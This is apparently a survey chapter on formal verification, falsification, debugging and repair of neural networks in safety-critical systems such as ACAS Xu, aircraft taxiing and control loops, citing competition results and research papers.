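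*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports an independent test of DNNF, using its version of projected gradient descent. On ACAS Xu, DNNF found 41 of the 47 known violations, while simple random tests found 28. Over all the benchmarks, DNNF found 55 violations, while the best two verifiers found 177 each. Much of this gap comes from two image benchmarks. DNNF has no results on one of them, where the best two verifiers found 42 and 43 violations. On the other, DNNF found two violations and the same verifiers found 52 each. Both benchmarks contain only robustness properties, so a lack of support for general specifications cannot explain that part of the gap.

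The reduction algorithm can handle more kinds of property than the program, DNNF. In the survey of 17 benchmarks, the algorithm could handle every property in 16 benchmarks, all except the one on adaptive cruise control, while DNNF could handle every property in 13. DNNF accepts only boxes, or unions of boxes, as input sets, so it can run only 50 of the 200 original driving properties. The other 150 describe changes in brightness, changes in contrast or a limit on the total change to the pixels. The algorithm can also handle comparisons between two networks once an engineer has joined them into one.

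### Using the reduction on physical systems

Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied DNNF to systems that are not neural networks, such as a car's automatic transmission and an aircraft's ground collision avoidance system. They simulated each system many times and trained a network to imitate it. The network takes the starting state, the control inputs and a time, and predicts the state at that time. The requirement that the system never enter an unsafe region then becomes an input-output property of the network, and DNNF can rewrite that property as a robustness specification for an adversarial attack to test.

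The reduction is exact for the network, but the network only approximates the system. Kundu and colleagues therefore simulate the real system on every counterexample. If the system stays safe, they exclude that input and search again. In one problem, they discarded up to five false counterexamples before finding a real one.

This approach found violations in 14 of the 24 problems it could attempt. It could not attempt the other 13 because their requirements relate several moments to each other, such as "the distance must reach 15 at some point in every 30-second period". The network predicts one moment at a time, so no condition on a single output can express these requirements. Kundu and colleagues also trained a simpler model, a decision tree, to predict the temporal-logic robustness score of each run. It guided their simulations to violations in 33 of all 37 problems, including 23 of the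 same 24.

On the imitation networks, projected gradient descent attacks found violations in all 14 problems, while the verifier nnenum found them in 11. One of the three it missed was a navigation problem in which only about 0.003% of random simulations were unsafe. The attack succeeded there in five of ten runs, taking 18 minutes on average. nnenum was much faster on several easier problems, in one case taking 4 seconds when the attack took more than 16 minutes. These times exclude network training, which took up to 4.3 hours per network.

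### Where the limit lies

The reduction shows that attack programs are restricted to robustness by their interface, not by their search method. Such a program takes a classifier, a starting input and a radius, and DNNF supplies all three. Bak and colleagues report that, for the 2021 competition, the team behind the verifier OVAL instead adapted an existing gradient attack to search for violations of general properties directly. OVAL found all 47 violations on ACAS Xu, although its branch-and-bound search may have found some of them.

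In 2025, Dankworth and Schwalbe still said that current attacks could falsify only the class a network outputs. That fairly describes attack programs as most people use them, but an engineer can overcome the limit by adding a few layers or changing a few lines of code.

Neither solution removes the need for an input-output specification. After the reduction, the robustness property for a drone, an aircraft or a clothing classifier is the same and requires the answer "no violation" throughout the unit cube. Everything specific to the drone, including the probability of 0.1 and the limit of 5 degrees, is in the added layers, and someone had to choose those numbers first. Even if the extended network is robust, the original network may not be robust in the usual sense. DroNet could satisfy its property and still change its output from −4 to 4 degrees when a single pixel changes.

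## What can an input-output specification not express?

An input-output specification defines which outputs are allowed for each input, so it applies to each run of a network separately. It cannot express a comparison between two runs, a requirement on a controller's decisions over time, or a limit on how often the network may fail. Engineers can express the comparisons, and some requirements over time, as input-output specifications on a larger network built around the original one. Testing a limit on the failure rate requires statistics, because a single counterexample cannot show that the limit has been exceeded.

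### Requirements that compare two runs

Global robustness requires any two sufficiently close inputs, anywhere in the input domain, to receive the same class or similar outputs. Monotonicity requires an output never to fall (or never to rise) when one chosen input rises. Both requirements concern pairs of inputs. Local robustness also compares inputs, but one of them is fixed, so the engineer knows the desired class in advance and can check any other input with a single run. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that global robustness has no such reference point. A counterexample must therefore be a pair of inputs. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs a hyperproperty. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) makes the same distinction between local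 and global robustness.

No input-output specification is equivalent to global robustness. A network that returns the same output for every input is globally robust, whatever that output is. An equivalent specification would have to accept all of these constant networks, so it would have to allow every output at every input. It would then accept every network, including those that are not robust. The same argument applies to monotonicity, because constant networks are also monotonic. Adding more input-output properties does not help, and neither does letting the permitted outputs depend on the input.

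The simplest version of global robustness, which requires the same class for any two close inputs, asks for too much. As with a complete cover of robust balls, one class would have to win throughout a connected input domain. Boetius and Leue describe two ways to avoid this:

- *A tolerance on the scores.* Close inputs may have slightly different scores, as Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017. Over many small steps, these differences can add up to a change of class.
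- *An extra answer, "not robust here".* Two close inputs must receive the same class unless the network gives the extra answer for at least one of them. The braking network could answer "continue" up to 0.74, "brake" from 0.78 and "not robust here" in between. No two inputs within 0.03 of each other would then receive "continue" and "brake".

A network that always outputs "not robust here" meets the second version, and a network that always outputs "continue" meets both versions. Global robustness covers the whole input domain, but it does not require any output to be correct.

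Comparing a network with a compressed copy raises a similar difficulty. The copy must return nearly the same output as the original for every input, so the specification has to contain the original network to define which outputs are permitted.

### Joining two copies of the network

Boetius and Leue turn a requirement on two runs into an ordinary property of a larger network, which has three parts:

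1. The front part converts one long list of numbers into two inputs. For global robustness, the list contains an input x and a change d, with every coordinate of d between −ε and ε. The front part returns x and x + d, and moves the second back into the input domain if it has left it.
2. Two identical copies of the original network process the two inputs.
3. The last part computes a satisfaction function from both inputs and both outputs. With a tolerance on the scores, this is the tolerance minus the largest difference between corresponding scores.

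The original network meets the requirement exactly when the larger network returns at least zero for every permitted list. ReLU units can compute the necessary maxima and absolute values, so the construction is exact. *CertiFair* (2022) uses the same idea to check whether a network treats similar individuals similarly, and calls the larger network a product network.

The front part is easy to get wrong. In Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity, it requires the chosen input to be at least as high in the second run as in the first, but lets all the other inputs differ freely. If the chosen input is distance, two situations with the same distance and different speeds meet this condition in either order. Read literally, the formula would therefore force the network to return the same output for both, so the output could depend only on the distance. Requiring the other inputs to be equal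 corrects this. It also makes the problem smaller, because the list then needs only the original inputs and one shift.

For global robustness, the joined network has twice as many inputs and ReLU units as the original, so an ACAS Xu network goes from five inputs to ten and from 300 units to 600. If a verifier halves every input range once, it has to examine 32 boxes for the original network and 1,024 for the joined one.

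Bounds on the outputs also become less useful. Suppose a score lies between 0 and 1000 over the whole domain and never differs by more than 5 between close inputs. A tool that bounds the two copies separately can establish only that the difference lies between −1000 and 1000. To get a tighter bound, it has to take into account that the copies share their weights and receive almost the same input. According to Boetius and Leue, the verifiers of 2017 could not prove global robustness in practice, but specialised methods have since succeeded. Boetius and Leue did not test their own, more general construction. Falsification is easier because existing falsifiers can search the joined network with their usual methods, though each step requires about two runs.

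### What a VNN-LIB query can say

VNN-LIB is the standard language for writing queries to neural network verification tools. A version 1.0 query lists conditions on the numbered inputs and outputs of one network, which is stored in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. The query cannot refer to a second network, a second run or a hidden layer.

Benchmark proposers therefore built into the network whatever they could not write in the query. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers of LinearizeNN added a skip connection, which copies the inputs to the output, and a linear layer that evaluates the formula for the steering output. The constraint calculations in the power-grid benchmark and the system models in cersyve are similar workarounds. Roy and colleagues object to merging networks in this way because the merged file is not the one that will run in the product, and because a verifier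 cannot transfer bounds from one copy to another.

Their version 2.0, which they presented in May 2026, allows a query to declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and to refer to hidden layers. An invented query about monotonicity in ACAS Xu would, in words, do the following:

- Declare a network f with five inputs A and five outputs B.
- Declare a second network, equal to f, with inputs C and outputs D.
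- State that A and C lie in the permitted ranges and agree in everything except the distance to the intruder, which is at least as large in C.
- State that the score for clear of conflict is higher in D than in B.

In ACAS Xu, lower scores are better, so a solution would be a pair of situations in which moving the intruder further away raises the score for "clear of conflict". The answer "unsat" would prove this never happens. "Equal to" means both declarations use the same file. A query can also declare two networks "isomorphic", meaning they have the same structure but may have different weights, for example after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect this information to make verifiers drastically faster, but they report no timings.

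Version 2.0 permits addition, subtraction and multiplication, so an engineer can write the disc y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1 directly. It has no sine or cosine, so the power-grid benchmark still needs its extra layers. Accounts differ on how much arithmetic version 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues say it had the same operations, while Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it lacked. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so in practice the operations available depended on the tool.

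The 2026 competition hardly tested the new features. Every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, so tools could fall back on the older one. Only four benchmarks, with 200 of the 3,618 problems, were available only in version 2.0. α,β-CROWN had the highest score on all four, but scores are relative to the best tool, so they don't show how many of the 200 problems it solved. David Shriver, one of the developers of DNNF, entered a new tool, Agate, which turns a whole query into a single network much as DNNF does. A late bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid, so its results are weak evidence of how well the method works.

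### Why single steps are not enough for a controller

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next input it receives. For example, a car is approaching a slower one and can reduce its closing speed by 5 metres per second every second. The engineers write the property "whenever the gap is 20 metres or less, brake fully".

One controller brakes fully at 20 metres and never earlier, so it satisfies the property at every input. If the car is closing at 15 metres per second, it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to match the other car's speed. It has only 20, so it hits the other car at 5 metres per second.

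A second controller brakes early when the car is closing fast, but at a closing speed of 1 metre per second it waits until the gap is 19.9 metres, so it violates the property between 20 and 19.9 metres. The violation is harmless because the gap shrinks by only another 0.1 metres before the speeds match, leaving the car 19.8 metres behind the other car.

A better property would make the braking distance depend on the closing speed, but finding it requires knowing how the car moves. The Lyapunov functions and safety certificates in LSNC-ReLU and cersyve apply the same idea to more complicated systems. Alternatively, an engineer can join copies of the controller and the equations of motion, one of each per time step. Ten seconds at ten decisions per second would need 100 copies of each.

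### Searching for violations over time

Signal temporal logic lets engineers state the requirement on the whole run. The grammar in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) combines conditions on a signal at one moment with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators that refer to a window of time:

- "always": the condition holds throughout the window;
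- "eventually": it holds at some moment in the window;
- "until": one condition holds until another becomes true, which must happen within the window.

The robustness score follows the minimum and maximum rules given earlier for "and", "or" and "always". "Eventually" takes the highest score in its window, and "not" reverses the score's sign.

A condition on a single output cannot express that a large error is acceptable if it does not last. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) includes such a requirement for a neural network that holds a magnet at a reference height. Whenever the height is off by more than a tolerance, it must return to within the tolerance in at most two time units and stay there for at least one. At a reference height of 2, the tolerance is 0.005 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.065. Suppose the reference has just changed and the magnet is off by 0.4. The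 score for this moment is the tolerance minus the largest error in the best one-unit period that starts within the next two time units. If that error is 0.045, the score is 0.065 − 0.045 = 0.02. If it is 0.08, the score is −0.015 and the requirement fails.

A falsifier lowers the score in a loop:

1. Describe the input signal by a few numbers. In one version of the magnet task, the reference takes three constant values in succession, each between 1 and 3.
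2. Simulate the system with this input.
3. Calculate the score and stop if it is negative.
4. Choose new numbers that are likely to lower the score, and repeat.

This needs a simulator but no access to the network's weights. The tool Breach, for example, first tries up to 64 combinations of extreme values, then adds evenly spread samples to bring the total to 100, and starts a local search from the best of them.

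The score can misdirect the search when a requirement mixes units. One of the competition's requirements for an automatic transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four time units. A run violates this only if the engine stays slow and the car goes fast. If a run peaks at 3,400 revolutions and a speed of 30, its score is the larger of 3,400 − 3,000 = 400 and 35 − 30 = 5. Making the car faster therefore doesn't improve the optimiser's score until the engine's peak is within a few revolutions of the limit.

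Reported violations also need checking. In 2021, the organisers reran them independently for the first time, and found configuration errors and numerical discrepancies.

### Proofs about whole control loops

In another category of the same yearly ARCH competition, tools try to prove properties of systems that neural networks control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, including cars, pendulums and a spacecraft. For each moment, the tools calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach, then check whether the set avoids the unsafe states. Any overestimate passes through the controller and the equations of motion again at the next step and can grow quickly. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, whereas the competition for isolated networks includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

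All four tools proved that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. None could prove that a spacecraft keeps to its speed limit while docking, although simulations suggest that it does. JuliaReach proved this only after the range of starting velocities was halved.

On a navigation task, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove that an ordinary controller was safe, but only 2.3 seconds to prove it for a controller trained on sets of inputs to make it more robust. A robust controller can still steer a robot into an obstacle, but here robustness made the safety proof much faster.

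An input-output specification describes only the network, so it cannot express the timing of the control loop, which can affect whether the system meets its requirement. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement. A fourth, immrax, modeled the same controller as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and found a violation.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends towards it. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. To simplify the problem, the tools modelled a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, or one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

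| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

No controller could meet the requirement in the last two rows. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is 10.73 feet per second squared, a third of gravity. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and applies this acceleration from the start is still only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. At 28.5 feet per second, the gap is 93.5 feet. The aircraft are then still 23 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so this is not yet a near collision, and the violations point to a fault in the requirement. The second row is more informative about the network, because there the pilot's choice of acceleration determines whether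 the requirement is violated. The proofs are also narrower than the requirement, since they cover only two ways of choosing the acceleration, not every possible sequence.

Control loops have no standard language like VNN-LIB, and the participants still exchange these requirements as plain text.

### Limits on how often a network may fail

Some requirements permit failures as long as they are rare. For a probability distribution D over the inputs and a permitted rate p, such a requirement reads

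P(N(x) ∉ Y) ≤ p, with x drawn from D.

With p = 0, this is close to an ordinary property. With p above zero, a single counterexample does not refute it. If D is continuous, no finite number of counterexamples can refute it, because a finite set of points has probability zero. Joining more copies of the network does not help either. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can only express whether some inputs meet its conditions, so it cannot include D or p.

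Random samples from D can provide evidence that a network meets the permitted violation rate or that it exceeds it. Suppose the permitted rate is 0.1% and an engineer finds 12 violations in 3,000 samples. At the permitted rate, the expected number is three, and the chance of finding 12 or more is less than 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that a network meets a permitted rate p, an engineer needs about 3/p samples without a violation, which is 30 million for a rate of one in 10 million. Counterexamples from a falsifier cannot replace these samples, because a falsifier searches for violations and finds far more of them than random sampling from D would.

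Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include methods that give probabilistic guarantees using conformal prediction, which draws conclusions from how sampled results rank. In its simplest form, if an engineer draws 999 inputs at random and the highest score among them is 1490, the next input drawn the same way has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 1490. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's version handles large networks and input sets better than its exact methods do. But the competition's properties concern every input in X, and a probabilistic guarantee doesn't rule out a counterexample and applies only to inputs drawn from D.

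## What does a counterexample tell an engineer who is debugging a network?

A robustness counterexample shows an engineer that a small change to one known input changes the network's answer. A counterexample to a written requirement shows which requirement the network broke and under what conditions. Either can result from a rounding error, a situation that could never occur, or a mistake in the specification, so an engineer has to rule these out before looking for a fault in the network.

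ACAS Xu's property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. Suppose a falsifier reports a violation in which the intruder is 58,000 feet behind the ownship and flying at 40 feet per second, and the score is 1512. The satisfaction function's value is 1500 − 1512 = −12, so the score exceeds the limit by less than 1%. The engineer can picture this encounter and rank it against other violations of the same property. But the report does not include a similar encounter that the network handles correctly.

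An engineer can normally compare a robustness counterexample with the input that the box surrounds, which the network classifies correctly. If the network has only five inputs, the comparison may show that a small change in one angle altered the advice. In a digit image, however, all 784 pixels may differ slightly, and the differences may not suggest a cause.

When a system violates a written requirement, engineers can also search for a similar case that satisfies it. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) presents DeCaF, a tool for systems that combine software with physical machinery. It starts from a failed run and looks for the smallest, precisely timed changes to the input signals that would have prevented the failure.

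### Does the violation occur on the deployed software?

An engineer can check a counterexample by running it once in the software that will operate in the product. The result can differ from the falsifier's because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the number format and the order of the calculations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 1. Subtracting before adding gives 1 in both formats.

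Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this effect by adding neurons to a digit classifier. The neurons calculate sums of this kind and switch the network to wrong answers in certain computing environments. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classified 0.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled one image at a time, and 98.11% when the same software handled ten at a time. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the fault that depended on the number format. Because Szász and colleagues sabotaged these networks, the results show how much a deployed network can differ from the verified one, but not how often this happens.

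Rounding can also create small violations without sabotage. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), a function used in some networks. In exact arithmetic, its value always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Conversely, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that a counterexample calculated with real numbers may not exist on the floating-point network.

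Proving a property of the program code itself would avoid this mismatch, but current tools do this poorly. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code, and on average the tools gave correct verdicts for 11% and incorrect ones for 3%. Re-running a counterexample is much easier because it requires no proof.

In the verification competition, a tool that claims a violation must prove it with a counterexample, which the organisers re-run. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers run the networks in ONNX Runtime and ignore the outputs that tools list, because some were missing or differed from ONNX Runtime's. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 results from Agate, the tool with the late bug, as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

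An engineer can follow the same practice with the product's own number format, hardware and batch size (the number of inputs processed together). If the order of calculations varies between runs, one run is not enough. A violation by a wide margin is more likely to persist across such differences than a violation by a millionth. The engineer can also run a black-box falsifier directly on the deployed software, because the falsifier needs only inputs and outputs.

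### Can the input occur in operation?

Input sets often contain numbers that have no meaning in the real system. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Specifications commonly allow every value in between, because checking 0 and 1 as separate cases makes verification slower. A falsifier could then return a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither "yes" nor "no". The engineer can discard it and search again with the input fixed at 0 and then at 1.

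A combination of inputs can be impossible even when each value is realistic. The Collins Aerospace networks read sensor measurements from successive moments, and a box around such measurements might include temperatures that rise and fall faster than they could in a real engine.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the images a network will meet in operation usually have no precise definition. A counterexample to a property over all images may be random noise, whereas a robustness counterexample at least lies close to a real image. However, a camera might never produce the exact pixel changes that an attack finds. These changes matter more if someone could tamper with the image.

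Searching over physical conditions produces counterexamples that are easier to judge. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) varied the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's position in a flight simulator. They argue that the resulting failures, unlike pixel-level adversarial examples, could easily arise in the real world. That claim depends on how closely the simulated images resemble those from a real camera.

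### Is the specification right?

A robustness check can report an error even when the network's new answer is reasonable. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten 0 that also resembles a 6. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered version of the image that the network classified as 6. The researchers consider either answer acceptable and call such a counterexample a false positive.

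To measure how common false positives are, they ran nine other digit classifiers on each counterexample and accepted any label that at least three of them produced. For one network and a radius of 0.03, this method marked 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) as false positives. Checking the images by eye, they found that 13 of the 48 were real errors, while 44 of the other 647 were false positives. That makes 79 false positives (35 + 44), or 11.4% of the 695 counterexamples. The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the corresponding counts give 5.7%.

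Afzal and colleagues then changed the specification. If the other classifiers accept both 4 and 9 for the original image, for example, the network may give either answer anywhere in the box. On the same digit network, false positives fell from 79 to 22. The number of real errors found rose from 616 to 660, because the search no longer stopped at an acceptable answer and could continue to an unacceptable one. The new specification joins the permitted classes with "or", so it is no longer a robustness property even in the wide sense. It also relies on the other classifiers, so a label they wrongly accept could hide a real error.

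Written requirements can also be too strict. Property 2 for ACAS Xu ruled out behaviour that turned out to be acceptable, and no controller could meet the VerticalCAS requirement at the two fastest descent rates. Such a mistake applies to the whole requirement, so correcting the text once removes all the false counterexamples. A robustness specification for images needs a separate decision about which classes are acceptable for each image.

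An engineer can also make mistakes when translating a requirement for a tool. Because the specification file describes violations, the engineer has to negate the requirement by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. If the engineer forgets, the tool returns inputs for which the network behaves correctly. The engineer can catch this mistake by testing the file on a few outputs known to be right or wrong.

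Units are another source of error, because the ACAS Xu networks use rescaled numbers. Alberti and colleagues convert the network's output to a score in the original units by multiplying it by about 373.95 and adding 7.52, so the limit of 1500 in property 1 becomes about 3.99 in the network's units. An engineer who left 1500 in the file would in effect allow scores up to about 561,000. A falsifier would then probably find no counterexamples, and the mistake may go unnoticed, whereas a requirement that is too strict produces counterexamples that can expose the error.

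Alberti and colleagues' platform, CAISAR, lets engineers write limits in physical units and automatically adds the conversion to the network. When run on the converted networks, one tool reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9, which should have none. An engineer could catch such errors by running the original network on the reported inputs.

### Is the failure a point or a region?

A single counterexample doesn't show how far the failure extends. If the network has only a few inputs, an engineer can investigate this by sampling nearby points. For example, the engineer could run an ACAS Xu network on 1,000 points around the counterexample, changing each of the five inputs by up to 1% of its range. If 900 of these points violate the property, the failure covers most of that small box. If only two do, the failure may cover just a sliver of it, and the engineer should check again that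 it occurs on the deployed software.

A robustness search can show how far a failure extends only within the chosen radius. If the network gives the wrong answer all the way out to that radius, the failure may continue far beyond it.

Some tools calculate the whole region of counterexamples. The verifier NNV, for example, can do so when its exact analysis is feasible. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) explains that such a region shows where and how widely a network fails, and that a compact description of it can support a safer fallback. For example, a backup controller could take over whenever the inputs enter the region. Calculating the region exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, so most methods approximate it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund,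 Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) estimates the proportion of inputs that satisfy a specification, including for image networks when stickers or lighting obscure part of the picture.

An approximate region can be too large and still be useful for retraining. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a method that draws states from the region and checks each one before training on it. So harmless states in the region only waste some samples, whereas violations outside it would remain uncorrected.

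### What in the training data explains the failure?

Fremont and colleagues traced failures to their causes in TaxiNet, an experimental aircraft-taxiing system from Boeing. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading angle. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In most tests, the aircraft could start up to 8 metres away, so the researchers instead required it to come within 1.5 metres in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second simulation.

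The VerifAI toolkit varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, the system met the requirement 55% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. VerifAI recorded the conditions of each run along with its temporal-logic robustness score.

Plotting this score against each condition revealed three patterns:

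- **Early morning.** The system consistently failed in dim light.
- **A runway intersection.** The aircraft veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it. Another runway crosses there, and the markings are obscured.
- **Clear afternoons.** Performance varied irregularly although the runway was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image during these hours. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the irregular variation disappeared.

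They also had to find out which part of the system was at fault. They repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the system met the requirement every time. The controller could therefore complete these runs with the correct position and heading, so the failures came from the network's estimates.

A robustness search around recorded images would probably not have identified the shadow as a cause, because a moving shadow changes large areas of the image by much more than the small amounts such a search normally allows.

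Boeing had not told the researchers which training images it had used, so they could not look for gaps in the data directly. Instead, they trained new networks on different images, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
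| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The new images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, which strongly suggests that the original set covered these conditions poorly. The intersection remained difficult until the researchers included more images of it. Even then, the aircraft typically strayed several metres from the centreline there, and performance on the rest of the runway was worse than with the other two new sets. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a failure rate of 14% is still far too high for a safety-critical system.

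Adding images of known failures to the training data did not reliably help. The appendix to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes how the network that had reached 82% was trained further with 20% more images. Images of general conditions raised the result to 85%, images from the conditions where the network failed most often left it at 82%, and images of the intersection lowered it to 73%. An engineer who has found the cause of a failure therefore still has to retest the whole system after retraining. Some repair methods instead offer guarantees about the specification.

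Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, retrained a network without first diagnosing individual failures. The network detects helipads so that a drone can land on them. They suspected that the apparent size of the helipad and the brightness of the image would matter, so they varied two settings that control how much each differs across the training images. For each combination of settings, they retrained the network and counted successful landings in a simulator. They used a statistical model to choose the next combination, favouring those whose predicted success rate was high or very uncertain.

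Rasul and Yoon report better landing performance and more precise estimates of the success rate. They evaluate the network by how the whole aircraft behaves, as in the taxiing study. But the search can only show which of the chosen settings work better. If landings failed because a shadow crossed the helipad, an engineer would still have to examine the failed runs to find that out.

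## How are networks repaired against a specification, and how well does it work?

Repair changes a trained network so that it satisfies a specification it violated, while keeping its performance as high as possible. Recent methods can do this for an ACAS Xu network in a few seconds and prove that the repaired network satisfies the property. But most ACAS Xu repairs in published comparisons target a single property, and researchers have rarely measured how a repair affects other requirements.

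### The repair problem

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe repair as an optimisation problem with a condition attached. With θ for the network's weights and constants, and λ(θ) for the loss used in training, the task is to

minimise λ(θ) such that N_θ(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X, for every property (X, Y) in the specification.

This is ordinary training with an added condition. The loss is still needed, because a useless network could satisfy the condition. For example, an ACAS Xu network that always returned the scores (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) would satisfy property 2, because clear of conflict never has the highest score. But it would advise clear of conflict in every situation, including just before a collision.

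Adversarial training is a common way to make classifiers more robust. Engineers run an attack, add the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and train the network again. This requires one correct label for every counterexample. A slightly altered image of a digit keeps its original label, but a counterexample to property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict", has four acceptable labels. Property 1 limits the size of a score, which no label can express.

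Adversarial training also gives no guarantee, even for robustness, because it corrects only the examples the attack found. In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) note that retrained networks are usually more robust, but that attacks adapted to them often still succeed.

Repair is harder than verification. A verifier searches for an input that violates the property with the weights fixed, while a repair tool must find weights for which no such input exists. Cohen and Stricman describe the repair problem as complete for Σ₂, a complexity class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies a version that may change at most k weights, each to a value from a finite list. It proves that this version is in Σ₂ and conjectures that it is Σ₂-complete.

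Limiting the number of changed weights leaves more of the existing safety evidence valid. The same paper notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and round them afterwards, rather than searching only among the weights a computer can store. A repair that only just satisfies a property could violate it again after rounding.

### How SpecRepair works

SpecRepair turns the condition into a penalty that ordinary training can reduce:

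1. Search for a counterexample to each property, using the global optimiser described earlier.
2. Give each counterexample xᵢ a penalty weight μᵢ = 1.
3. Retrain the network with the loss λ(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(N_θ(xᵢ))), where f is the satisfaction function of the violated property.
4. Run the network on the counterexamples again. Double the weight of each one that still violates its property and return to step 3, until none does.
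5. Search for new counterexamples. If there are any, repair them too. If there are none, call a verifier, which either proves the specification, returns a counterexample that the search missed, or gives up.

With the satisfaction function, training does not need a correct label. In the earlier violation of property 1, the clear-of-conflict score is 1512, so the penalty is 12μ. Training can reduce this penalty by lowering the score, whatever advisory the network gives.

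An invented network with one adjustable weight w shows why the doubling matters. Suppose the training loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3, and the counterexample disappears only when w is at most 2.2. The combined loss is

(w − 3)² + μ · max(0, w − 2.2).

With μ = 1, this is lowest at w = 2.5, so the counterexample remains. With μ = 2, it is lowest at w = 2.2, which removes the counterexample. The repair raises the training loss from 0 to 0.64. The penalty is zero when w is 2.2 or less, so training does not lower w any further. If the network meets the specification at a neighbouring input only when w is at most 2.1, that input is still a counterexample, and SpecRepair has to search again. This example does not show whether such a loop must end.

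Step 3 uses the original training data to preserve the network's performance. The ACAS Xu data are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues drew inputs evenly from the whole input range and used the original network's outputs as the correct answers.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools on 34 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of three hours per case.

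- *nRepair*, the method of Dong and colleagues, corrects the network separately in different parts of the input set.
- *DL2* adds logical constraints to the training loss but does not prove that the trained network satisfies them.
- *Minimal modification* uses the verifier Marabou to look for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies the property.

In the table, accuracy is the share of sampled inputs for which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original. Score error is the average difference between the two networks' scores.

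| Tool | Repaired | Failed | Unknown | Timed out | Median accuracy | Median score error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 1996.1 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – | – | 10,832 s |

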